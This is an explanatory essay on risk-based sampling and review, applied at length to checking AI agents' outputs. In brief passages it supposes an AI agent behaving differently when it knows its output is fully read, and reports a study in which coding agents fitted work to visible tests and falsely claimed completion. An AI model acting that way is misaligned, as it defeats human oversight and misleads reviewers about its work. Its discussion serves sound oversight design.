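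US inspectors have found similar faults. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) lists unrepresentative samples of revenue, investments and loans among the common deficiencies. In 39% of the audits inspected, the auditor had not obtained enough evidence to support its opinion, down from 46% a year earlier. Both percentages include failures unrelated to sampling.

The PCAOB selects some audits by risk and others at random, which gives a rough check on its targeting. For 2024, it expected to report serious deficiencies in about 37% of the audits selected by risk and 19% of those selected at random. For 2023, however, the rates were nearly equal, at 40% and 39%. Neither comparison is conclusive, because the two groups may contain different mixes of firms, and deficiency rates vary widely between firms.

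PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26% of the audits they reviewed at the four largest firms in 2023 and 20% in 2024. *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (Accounting Today) reports that the number at Deloitte fell from nine of 63 audits in 2024 to three of 64 in 2025. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) questions whether such results are credible. The share of audits in which inspectors find a deficiency can fall because auditors improve or because inspectors miss more. The PCAOB could tell these apart by having a second team inspect some of the same audits without knowing what the first team found.

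## Changing inspection levels as results come in

When an auditor finds that a control has failed, they test more invoices. Factories make this kind of adjustment using rules set in advance, which specify how many defects trigger closer inspection and how long a good run must last before inspectors can relax. These rules build on *acceptance sampling*, in which an inspector checks a random sample from a batch, or *lot*, and accepts or rejects the whole lot based on the number of defects in the sample.

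### Accepting or rejecting a lot

A simple plan needs a sample size n and an *acceptance number* c, the most defects the sample may contain. *Inspection Procedures*, from the quality handbook of the telephone-equipment maker Western Electric, uses n = 100 and c = 5 as an example. Under this plan, inspectors accept about 80% of lots when 4% of the product is defective, about 45% at a defect rate of 6%, 20% at 8%, and almost none at 12%.

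Such a plan achieves little when every lot comes from the same steady process. The textbook *Statistical Quality Control* considers a factory that checks five parts from each lot of 50 and rejects the lot if any is defective. If the process always produces 4% defectives, inspectors reject 18.5% of lots, but accepted lots are still 3.6% defective. The only gain comes from the five parts they checked, as Mood's theorem implies. Acceptance sampling is more useful when lots differ, or when rejections push the supplier to improve. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1999), an edition of the main international standard, ISO 2859-1, explicitly aims to push suppliers in this way, through the "economic and psychological pressure" of rejection.

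Many firms used to check a fixed percentage of each lot, which protects small lots far less than large ones. Suppose 4% of items are defective, and inspectors check 10% of each lot and reject it if they find any defect. They will accept 81% of lots of 50 but less than 2% of lots of 1,000. The protection depends mainly on how many items inspectors check. A team that reviews 10% of every agent's work therefore learns much less about an agent with 50 outputs a week than about one with 1,000.

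### Separate limits for each class of defect

The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (MIL-STD-105E, 1989) sorts defects by consequence. The examples below come from the tank factory.

| Class | Likely effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Endangers people, or stops a major item such as an aircraft from doing its job | Loose lid bolt |
| Major | Causes a failure, or makes the product much less usable | Inlet pipe that does not fit |
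| Minor | Has little effect on use | Scratched paint |

Each class of defect can have its own *acceptance quality limit* (AQL), the highest average defect rate considered satisfactory over a continuing series of lots. One military specification, *MIL-T-48134A (MU)*, requires inspectors to check every item for critical defects. It allows sampling for other defects, with an optional AQL of 0.40% for each major defect and 0.65% for each minor one. The consequence of a defect therefore sets the starting level of inspection, before any results are available.

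These limits are cruder than the break-even rule. If a major defect cost 100 times as much as a minor one and both cost the same to check, the break-even rates would differ by a factor of 100, while these two AQLs differ by a factor of 1.6. The blog post *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output* (tianpan.co) suggests a wider gap for AI agents, with limits of 4% for cosmetic faults in generated documents and 0.1% for wrong refund decisions. But a low limit is hard to enforce with a small sample. If reviewers check 50 refunds and allow no errors, they will still accept a batch with 1% wrong decisions, ten times the limit, about 60% of the time.

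### Tightening and relaxing

Under ISO 2859-1, inspectors start at a level called *normal* and then follow the rules below, which SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* shows as a chart.

| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Inspectors reject two lots out of five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | They accept five lots in a row |
| Tightened to a halt | They have rejected five lots while on tightened inspection |
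| Normal to reduced | A score that builds up over successive good lots reaches 30 |
| Reduced to normal | They reject one lot |

The military standard has much the same rules, but it normally requires ten accepted lots in a row, with few defects in total, and steady production before reduced inspection can begin. After a halt, the supplier has to correct the cause before inspection resumes at the tightened level. Inspectors apply the rules to each class of defect separately, so the results for paint do not change how strictly they check pipes or bolts.

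Suppose the three levels use these plans for lots of 1,000 items:

| Level | Sample | Defects allowed | Lots accepted at 1% defective | Lots accepted at 4% defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80 | 2 | 95% | 37% |
| Tightened | 80 | 1 | 81% | 17% |
| Reduced | 32 | 1 | 96% | 63% |

Reduced inspection cuts checking by 60% and accepts good lots just as reliably, but it accepts nearly two-thirds of bad ones. A supplier therefore qualifies for it only after a long run of good lots and loses it after one rejection. If the defect rate jumps from 1% to 4% during reduced inspection, inspectors will, on average, reject their first lot and return to normal inspection at about the third lot. They will move to tightened inspection about three lots later.

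### Letting whole lots through

A supplier with a very good record can earn *skip-lot sampling*, in which inspectors check only some lots and accept the rest without inspection. Harold Dodge, a statistician at Bell Laboratories, introduced it in 1955, according to Perry's *Skip-Lot Sampling* (1990). The latest edition of ISO 2859-1, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), adds a procedure for moving to it from normal or reduced inspection. Both the supplier and the product have to qualify, and inspectors choose lots at random so that the supplier cannot predict which will be skipped.

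Instron's *Acceptance Sampling*, a software manual, describes a scheme in which lots earn points towards qualification by passing by a clear margin. The scheme uses the latest 20 lots or fewer. Where the plan allows three or more defects, a lot earns five points if it would have passed with an AQL two steps stricter.

Skipping lots saves work but delays the warning when quality falls. With the normal plan above and a defect rate of 4%, inspectors who open every lot let through an average of 0.6 bad lots before their first rejection. Inspectors who open one lot in four let through about 5.4, containing more than 200 defects.

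### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

Items from a conveyor, or outputs from an agent, arrive one at a time instead of in lots. Dodge had published a plan for this case in 1943, which Hryniewicz (2011) describes in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*:

1. Check every item until i in a row are good.
2. Then check only a fraction f, chosen without bias.
3. On finding a defect, go back to step 1.

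Suppose i is 50, f is 10% and 1% of items are defective. Step 1 takes 65 items on average, because each defect restarts the count. Step 2 then lasts for an average of 1/(f × p) = 1,000 items, of which inspectors check 100. Over a full cycle they check 165 items out of 1,065, or 15.5%. The general formula is

average share inspected = f / [f + (1 − f)(1 − p)ⁱ].

The table shows the results for other defect rates. The last column assumes that inspectors find every defective item they check and replace it with a good one.

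| Defect rate before inspection | Average share inspected | Defect rate after inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.5% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 15.5% | 0.84% |
| 4% | 46% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 96% | 0.44% |

As the process gets worse, inspectors spend more of their time on step 1, so the defect rate after inspection never averages more than about 2.2%. Dodge called this maximum the *average outgoing quality limit*.

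The 2.2% limit assumes a constant defect rate. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that a limit still exists without that assumption. For this plan, it is 15%. As Hryniewicz explains, reaching it would take an "evil demon" who knows what the inspector is doing, which critics consider hardly realistic. The demon would make only good items during step 1 and only bad ones during step 2. A supplier who takes more care when inspectors are checking everything behaves a little like this, and so would an AI agent that worked differently when it could tell that people were reading all its output.

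A sudden fall in quality is more likely. During step 2, each defective item has a one-in-ten chance of being checked, so an average of nine get through before inspectors find one, whatever the new defect rate is. Those nine cost $180 if a missed defect costs $20, and $450,000 if it costs $50,000. Checking half of the items instead of a tenth would cut the average from nine to one. A firm can therefore choose f, the fraction of items checked, according to the consequence of a defect.

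Under Dodge's plan, inspectors return to full checking after a single defect, which makes their workload hard to organise. In 1951 Dodge and Torrey proposed a version in which inspectors return to full checking only if a second defect turns up soon after the first. This version reacts more slowly when quality falls sharply, so they also designed one in which inspectors check the next four items after any defect and resume full checking if one of those is bad.

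### What the plans need

All of these plans require all items to come from one process. ISO tells users to treat each producer or production process separately, and tianpan.co applies the same principle to agents. Suppose an agent produces 900 documentation edits, one of them faulty, and 100 database migrations, ten of them faulty. A reviewer who samples 80 of the 1,000 outputs and allows up to two defects will accept the mixed batch about 95% of the time. A separate sample of 20 migrations would contain at least one faulty migration about 90% of the time.

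Someone also has to act on a bad result. Western Electric warns that Dodge's limit on outgoing defects no longer holds if nobody does the full check the plan calls for. In its factories, the production department did this check while inspectors kept sampling the items that passed, which gave production a reason to fix the process. For agents, tianpan.co recommends that when a sample fails, a person review the rest of the batch and audit what the same workflow has recently merged.

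Slow reviews also weaken the protection. If an agent releases 1,000 outputs a day, 5% of them faulty, and reviewers take a day to read a 10% sample, about 45 more faulty outputs go out unexamined during that day.

The last requirement is enough output. An agent that produces ten outputs a week would need at least five weeks to complete step 1 with i = 50, and ISO intends its scheme mainly for series long enough for the switching rules to operate. For shorter production runs, *Standard Practice for Single- and Multi-Level Continuous Sampling* includes a variant of Dodge's plan with a smaller i, which lets sampling start sooner but on less evidence. Even 50 good items in a row show only that the defect rate is probably below 6%, by the rule of three.

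### When the process changes

A good inspection record is evidence about the process that made the parts. If a supplier moves production to a new machine, the old record no longer shows how often the parts are faulty, even if the part number and supplier stay the same. The military standard calls for lots made under essentially the same conditions, and under it reduced inspection ends when production becomes irregular, even if no lot has failed. Western Electric considered it proper to inspect every item when a job was just going into production.

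Replacing an agent's AI model is a change of process in this sense. The new model may make fewer mistakes overall but different ones, in places where reviewers have stopped looking. A rewritten prompt, a new tool or a new kind of task can have the same effect. A team that relaxes review because of a good track record should therefore log the model version and prompt behind each output, and start a new record when either changes.

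Reviewers need not take long to build the new record. Suppose that nine in ten model replacements leave the defect rate at 0.1%, and the other one raises it to 5%. If reviewers check the first 50 outputs after a replacement and find no defects, the chance that the replacement was bad falls from 10% to about 1%. For an agent that produces 1,000 outputs a week, those checks cover only 5% of one week's outputs. If an agent produces 100 outputs a month and its model changes monthly, reviewers will spend at least half their time in step 1, and sampling will save much less.

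When a new version closely resembles the last, the old record still helps the team estimate how likely the replacement is to go wrong, as the nine-in-ten figure does here. But the team cannot tell from it whether this particular replacement went wrong. If it did, continuing at a 10% sample would let an average of nine faulty outputs through before reviewers caught one.

### Clean records and grave defects

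A good record on common faults is little evidence about rare ones. Suppose an agent answers customers' emails. One reply in 100 gives a wrong date, which costs $5, and one in 20,000 sends a customer's records to a stranger, which costs $200,000. On average, wrong dates cost 5 cents per reply and leaks cost $10.

Reviewers who read 1,000 replies will probably find about ten wrong dates, but they have a 95% chance of finding no leaks. If the agent then makes fewer date errors, the team can reasonably check fewer dates, but it has learned almost nothing about leaks unless both faults have the same cause. A $3 check that reliably caught leaks would still be worth doing on every reply.

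The published tables don't help with a leak rate of one in 20,000, or 0.005%. The Department of Defense designed its plans for AQLs of 0.01% or more and describes them as unsuitable for defect rates measured in parts per million.

Having people read every reply may not catch every fault either. Western Electric found that products that had passed 100% inspection sometimes still contained a surprising number of defects, and blamed "inspection fatigue". Fatigue doesn't affect a program, so one could check every reply for records that don't match the customer's account, while people check a sample of replies for other faults.

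## Trials that compare tiered and uniform checking

The calculations behind sampling plans assume that reviewers find the same share of defects under every plan, and that someone has sorted the items sensibly. Either assumption can be wrong, so studies in which some items received less checking and researchers counted the errors that got through are a better test.

The first two studies below were *non-inferiority* trials, which test whether a cheaper method is worse than the usual one by more than a margin the researchers set in advance.

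### Monitoring medical research

*Monitors* visit hospitals that are testing a treatment, where they compare the trial's data with patients' medical records and look for breaches of the rules. Under the most thorough approach, they check every patient's data in full. In the ADAMON study, Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues (2017, *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*) randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 medical trials to either this approach or a tiered one.

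The researchers rated each medical trial by how dangerous its treatment was compared with standard care, whether anything else put patients or results at risk, and how simple its procedures were. They rated three trials as low risk and eight as intermediate. The tiered sites then received the following checks.

| | Visits | Patients whose key data monitors checked |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate risk, site with problems | Usually at least three a year | At least 50% |
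| Intermediate risk, site without problems | Usually at least one a year | At least 20% |
| Low risk | One in total | At least 20% |

In every tier, monitors also confirmed that each patient recruited so far existed and had consented. Under the plan, monitors checked the most serious matters in full and sampled the rest, and sites moved between tiers as results came in.

Auditors who did not know how each site had been monitored then examined the files of 1,618 patients. They found at least one major violation for 64% of patients at the extensively monitored sites and 59% at the tiered sites. After allowing for differences between trials and sites, Brosteanu and colleagues estimated almost no difference between the two approaches, and calculated that extensive monitoring could lower the share of patients with a major violation by 8.2 percentage points at most. Extensive monitoring took 2.7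 times as much time on site as tiered monitoring, and 5.2 times as much in the low-risk trials.

The margin was generous, since the researchers expected violations for about 7% of patients and would have accepted 12%. The result was well within that margin but does not rule out a smaller rise. If extensive monitoring gave a rate of 10%, the rate under the tiered plan could still be as high as 13.4%.

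A more basic problem is that neither kind of monitoring seems to have prevented many violations. Patients who joined a site late had about as many violations as those who joined early, although monitors had visited in between. Two methods that both do little will produce similar results, and ADAMON had no group of sites without visits to compare them with. To fill this gap, a sub-study of START, an international HIV trial, randomly assigned sites to annual visits or none.

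Many violations also had only minor effects. Of the 292 concerning consent, 180 involved the date beside the patient's signature. The reporting of *serious adverse events*, such as deaths and hospital stays, matters more. Extensively monitored sites had 128 such events that staff reported late or never, of which 23 (18%) were never reported. Tiered sites had 162, of which 50 (31%) were never reported. These are raw counts from a secondary analysis, but they suggest that the extra visits led staff to report some events late that they would otherwise never have reported. A firm copying the design might check every record of a serious event and sample the others.

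ADAMON gives better support for sampling as a way to learn about a process. Monitors found problems with 62% of the patients they checked at extensively monitored sites and 64% at tiered sites. The smaller sample at the tiered sites showed much the same picture of what was going wrong.

The researchers left out high-risk trials because the tiered plan would have checked them almost as thoroughly as the extensive plan. OPTIMON, a French comparison of risk-based and traditional monitoring, also covered only trials of low to intermediate risk. These designs can test whether lighter checks are safe for lower-risk trials, but not whether heavier checks on high-risk trials are worth their cost.

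There is also some doubt about what the tiers measure. *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* looked back at 43 studies monitored under the ADAMON framework and found that those rated high-risk had fewer problems. It suggests that teams plan such studies more carefully because they are strictly regulated. This pattern would be a serious fault in a rating meant to predict errors, but it is less serious in one that partly reflects how badly an error could hurt a patient.

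### One or two readers for a breast scan

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each scan. In the MASAI trial, an AI system scored the scans of about half of the 106,000 women for the likelihood of cancer, on a scale from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one read the rest. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

The most important outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final figures. The detection rates in the table come from the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

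| | With AI | Two readers for all |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who were cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, which implies that only about 12% of scans still had two readers.

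There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, just inside the limit of 1.20 the researchers had set. Because the interval includes 1, the trial does not prove that interval cancers fell. At the upper end, AI would add about one interval cancer for every 3,200 women.

Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the additional cancers would not have come to light before the next screening. Some would probably have turned up then, and others might never have caused harm, but all of them raise the share of cancers that screening found.

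MASAI also tested two changes at once. Radiologists read fewer scans twice, and they had the AI system's scores and marks to help them. That help may have made up for losses caused by dropping the second reader. A trial would need a third group, with AI help and two readers for every scan, to separate the two effects.

Some cancers fall into the lighter tier. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* applied the version used in MASAI to past Norwegian scans. That version gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening but only 45.0% of interval cancers. With a newer version, the share rose to 93.5% for cancers found at screening but barely changed for interval cancers, at 44.5%. Many interval cancers are probably invisible at screening, so a second reader would not have found all of them. Still, a ranking can get better at recognising defects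 that reviewers already find without getting better at recognising those they miss.

The score ranks scans only by how likely they are to show cancer, not by how much harm a missed cancer would do to the woman. Gommers and colleagues reported fewer invasive interval cancers with AI (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), which is reassuring, but the system did not sort the scans for that purpose.

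### Choosing which workplaces to inspect

In one programme, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) listed dangerous workplaces and chose some of them at random for inspection, so researchers could compare the inspected workplaces with similar ones that OSHA had not visited. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, or 9% of the roughly 27 expected without an inspection.

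The researchers used machine learning to estimate how many injuries OSHA would have prevented if it had chosen workplaces differently. It could have prevented up to twice as many as it did by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would prevent the most injuries. Choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well.

These two rules can rank workplaces differently. Suppose one workplace expects 40 serious injuries and an inspection would prevent 5% of them, while another expects 20 and an inspection would prevent 15%. Inspecting the first would prevent two injuries and inspecting the second would prevent three, even though the first has the higher risk. The break-even rule includes a catch rate for the same reason. Johnson and colleagues' result suggests that an inspector who can predict only the level of risk loses little by choosing workplaces on that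 basis.

The doubling is an estimate, because nobody has tried the new rules. It also applies only to workplaces that OSHA already considered dangerous, and it assumes that employers would not change their behaviour. Some might take less care if they could work out that a low predicted risk meant no inspection. Even so, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2024), in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, urged OSHA to use such predictions. It would be wise to keep some random inspections as well, because they would preserve the threat of a visit and because nobody could have measured what an inspection achieves without them.

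### Why people miss rare defects

So far, the case for tiers has been that they save effort. Experiments on *visual search*, in which people look for a target among other objects, suggest that tiers could also make reviewers better at finding defects.

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when about 1% did. This tendency to miss more targets when they are rarer is called the *low-prevalence effect*.

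Experts also miss more when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 scans with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the scans they read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 scans in one session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six. The radiologists knew the later session was an experiment, so rarity was not the only difference, although one might expect them to take more care with real patients.

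Part of the explanation is that people demand stronger evidence before they report something they rarely see. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were about 1.8 standard deviations more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. The true increase in reluctance may be smaller, because the larger studies found weaker effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

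People who report targets more readily also raise more false alarms, which adds to the work of review. In the study by Evans and colleagues, radiologists wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy scans in the clinic and 27% in the later session, although that difference could be due to chance.

Other researchers put more weight on attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) interrupted 60 people during a search to ask whether they were thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) instead attributes the misses to hasty responses, which people can often correct when given the chance. Shorter sessions might help a bored reviewer, and an undo button might help a hasty one, but neither would do much for a reviewer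 who looks carefully and dismisses a faint sign.

### Concentrating review where defects are common

Suppose an agent produces 10,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are difficult and have a 10% defect rate, and 9,000 are easy and have a 0.1% defect rate. The table applies the miss rates from the 2005 experiment to two ways of reviewing them.

| | Outputs read | Defects among them | Share faulty | Share missed | Defects found |
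|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything in one queue | 10,000 | 109 | 1.1% | 30% | 76 |
| Read only the difficult kind | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 16% | 84 |

Reviewers who skip the easy outputs and read only the remaining tenth find more defects than reviewers who read everything. They miss the nine defects in the easy outputs, but they catch more of the other hundred because they expect to find defects.

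The example probably overstates the gain. It assumes that reviewers cannot tell the two kinds apart, but people who recognise a difficult output may look harder at it even in a mixed queue. The size of the effect also varies between tasks, so people reading code may not miss exactly 16% or 30%. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game whose players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, far better than the 2005 volunteers managed at 1%, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

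A tier chosen for the consequences of failure may not get this benefit. If an agent makes 1,000 payments and one is wrong, a person who reads all of them is looking for a very rare error, and missing it may cause a large loss. Full review is weakest in this situation. Telling reviewers what is at stake may help a little, since *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that a higher reward for finding rare targets reduces the tendency to miss them. An automated check is likely to help more than this.

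Samples of low-risk items have the same problem. By the rule of three, 300 clean outputs put the defect rate below 1%, but only if reviewers catch every defect. If they catch 70%, the limit rises to 3/(0.7 × 300), or 1.4%, and if they catch 27%, as the players did with the rarest items, it rises to 3.7%. A clean result can also lead reviewers to expect fewer defects next time, and so to miss more of them.

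One remedy is to plant known defects, as airports do when they project fake weapons into images of luggage. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) added searches with a planted target to a task in which real targets were rare, and told people afterwards where the planted target had been. In one experiment, people found 76% of real targets, up from 68%, with no significant increase in false alarms. But when every planted target was the same kind, people got no better at finding the other kind. Planting spelling mistakes in an agent's emails would therefore probably not help reviewers notice a leaked customer record.

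Planted defects measure the catch rate, so they are useful even if they do not sharpen reviewers' attention. If reviewers find 14 of 20, the team can use 70% in its calculations instead of a guess. With only 20 planted defects, though, the true rate could easily be 50% or 85%. Before the output goes out, the team also has to remove any planted defects that reviewers missed.

Another option is to put the sampled low-risk items in the same queue as the risky ones. Adding 100 easy outputs to the 1,000 difficult ones lowers the share of faulty outputs from 10% to only about 9%, so reviewers would still expect to find defects. This should work best when the easy and difficult outputs have similar faults, since players of the game seem to have adjusted to how often each kind of item appeared.

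### Evidence on consequence and evidence on probability

MASAI and the visual search experiments are relevant only to tiers based on probability. They support moving reviewers towards items that are likely to be faulty, and that advice would be the same if every defect cost $20. The OSHA study is closer to risk in the full sense because it ranks workplaces by expected injuries, but it counts every serious injury equally. ADAMON is the most relevant to consequence, since its ratings included the danger of the treatment to patients. But as in the plan for nuclear pipe welds, consequence was only one part of the rating, so the result cannot show how much it contributed. ADAMON's auditors also counted violations, which are a poor measure of harm.

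A trial of tiers based on consequence alone would have to measure losses, and the largest losses are rare. Suppose one email in 20,000 leaks a customer's records under a uniform review rule, and a tiered rule would halve that. A firm would need nearly a million emails under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. It could get an answer much sooner by planting harmless imitation leaks and comparing how many each rule caught, but only if the imitations were as hard to spot as real leaks.

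## Estimating the consequence and defect rate of an agent's output

A firm whose agent sends 5,000 emails a month would need more than 30 years to put a million emails through each rule, so it has to decide now what to review, using estimates of what a faulty output would cost and how likely one is. The estimates can be rough, because they only need to show whether the defect rate is above or below break-even.

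### What decides the consequence

The harm from a wrong output depends mainly on whether anyone can undo it, how many people or systems it reaches, what access the agent has, and how soon a later check would expose the error. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's digital regulator, covers the first three factors and how much error the line of work can tolerate. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates agent failures on similar factors, including whether anyone could detect the problem before it did harm, but describes its ratings as illustrative and not validated.

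The table applies the four factors to three invented outputs. It assumes that a review costs $10 and catches every error.

| | Edit to an internal help page | Change to the code that adds tax to invoices | $8,000 payment to a supplier's new bank account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, in a minute | The code yes, but customers already have the invoices | Probably not |
| Reach | A few dozen staff | 500 invoices a day | One supplier |
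| Access the agent needs | Help pages | Billing system | Company bank account |
| When an error would come to light | Within days, when a reader notices | At the monthly reconciliation, 15 days later on average | About a month later, when the supplier complains |
| Loss from an error | $20 | $30,000 | $8,000 |
| Break-even defect rate | 50% | 0.03% | 0.13% |

Correcting 7,500 invoices at $4 each would cost $30,000. A programmer can restore the old code in minutes, but that doesn't correct the invoices customers already have. A team that considered only how easily each action could be undone would therefore wrongly rank the payment above the tax change. If a program compared the invoices with the official tax rates every night, an error would affect only about 500 of them and cost $2,000. Discovering the wrong payment a day later would save much less, unless the bank could still recall it.

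TinyFish, a software vendor, suggests focusing review where consequences can spread furthest before someone can interrupt them. A coding agent can run hundreds of steps on a separate copy of the code without affecting anything in use, while a purchasing agent can spend money in four steps.

An agent's access determines how bad its mistakes could get. An agent that can edit only help pages can't pay the wrong supplier. If it also has a password to the billing system, a bad help-page edit still costs $20, but the agent can now make much more expensive mistakes. Taking the password away removes that risk without any review.

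The table uses dollars because multiplying 1-to-5 scores for each factor would repeat the mistake in the risk priority number.

### Anthropic's study of tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some idea of how consequences vary among real agents. Researchers took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers' agents and had Claude rate the risk of each from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (could cause substantial harm). They then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores. Some of the groups were:

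| Group of calls | Average risk |
|---|---|
| Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 |
| Trading cryptocurrency | 2.2 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 |
| Checking that systems are running | 1.1 |

Most calls were low-risk. 73% appeared to have a human in the loop, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that average rate, an agent that makes 500 calls a day would still take about four irreversible actions daily.

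People had some part in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. If agents make more mistakes on complex tasks, people were less involved where mistakes were more likely. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. It also found that experienced users of its coding agent approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more often, so fewer approvals don't necessarily mean less supervision.

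Claude assigned these scores, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. They consider the scores useful for comparing actions but not as absolute measurements. In validation, Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the true percentages for human involvement are probably lower. The researchers could not follow an agent through a whole session or tell real actions from tests. They did not know whether any of the cryptocurrency trades took place, for example, so the score of 2.2 for trading may be reasonable even if it seems low. The data also come from one company's customers in late 2025 and early 2026, when nearly half of the calls were for software engineering.

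A person working with an agent may not check its output closely. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts, working with a coding agent, chose 86% of the time the option it had been randomly assigned to favour. Decisions of this kind often have more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent was not necessarily a mistake. But a firm should not assume that someone who worked alongside an agent will catch its errors as often as an independent reviewer would.

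### Past results and automated tests

The agent's record on the same type of task is the most direct evidence of its defect rate. If reviewers found faults in six of its last 400 changes to customers' addresses, the observed rate is 1.5%. If those reviewers catch only 75% of errors planted to test them, the true rate is probably nearer 2%. The record has to start again when the agent's model changes.

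A new type of task has no defect record. IMDA expects errors to be more likely when the agent plans its own steps, when the task needs many steps or difficult analysis, and when several agents interact. Contact with outside systems also exposes an agent to attack, because a web page can contain text written to mislead the agent. A team can use these factors to decide which new types of task to review in full until those tasks have a defect record.

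Automated tests give evidence about an individual output. Suppose 10% of an agent's code changes are faulty, and the tests catch 60% of faulty changes and never reject a good one. Of 1,000 changes, 900 good ones and 40 faulty ones will pass, so the defect rate among changes that pass is 4.3%.

The tests are less useful if the agent can see them and fits its code to them. If they catch only 10% of faulty changes, the defect rate among changes that pass is 9.1%, hardly better than before. *AgentSWE* (2026) found this sort of problem when it had coding agents build other agents and then tested the results on new cases. The coding agents fitted their work to the cases they could see, and claimed to have completed work when their own records showed otherwise. A team should therefore keep some tests where the agent can't read them, and should not count the agent's claim to have finished as evidence.

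### The model's stated confidence

A team can also ask a model how likely an output is to be correct. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three models on 100 difficult programming tasks. After each attempt, a separate agent using the same model read the proposed code and estimated its chance of success. In another version, the researchers told that agent to look for bugs first.

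| Model | Actual success | Average estimate | Average estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 47% |

Errors this large can change whether a team reviews the output. If a review costs $10 and a fault costs $20, the break-even defect rate is 50%. A team that believed the first model's estimate would put the defect rate at 27% and skip the review, even though the true rate was 65%.

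The estimates were also poor at separating good code from bad. In a random pair of one working and one faulty solution, the working one had the higher estimate only 51 to 58% of the time, depending on the model, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The sample was small and newer models have replaced all three, so a team should test the model it uses.

Overconfidence by itself is fairly easy to correct. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' confidence exceeded their success rate, but considered that confidence useful for ranking outputs. To turn the ranking into probabilities, a team can collect past outputs for which the agent stated about 90% confidence and count how many were correct. If 60% were, the team should treat a stated 90% as 60%.

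This correction, called *recalibration*, gives the right average but can't improve the ranking. If a model's estimate is 73% for every solution and 35% of them work, recalibration changes every estimate to 35%, which doesn't help in choosing which solutions to review. Looking for bugs did little more than recalibrate GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates, lowering them by 11 points for working code and 12 points for faulty code. The other two models' estimates fell more for faulty code, though the difference could be due to chance.

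The confidence cut-off for review also has to suit the model. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), which compared human and AI labelling of text, GPT-4o's stated confidence never exceeded 0.9. A rule that sent everything below that level to a person would have saved no work.

### Combining confidence with a record

A model's stated confidence is more informative alongside past results. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, built a system that finds the 50 past tasks most similar to the current one in content and stated confidence. It counts how many succeeded, gives the model a summary of those cases, prompts it for a new estimate, and averages the two figures.

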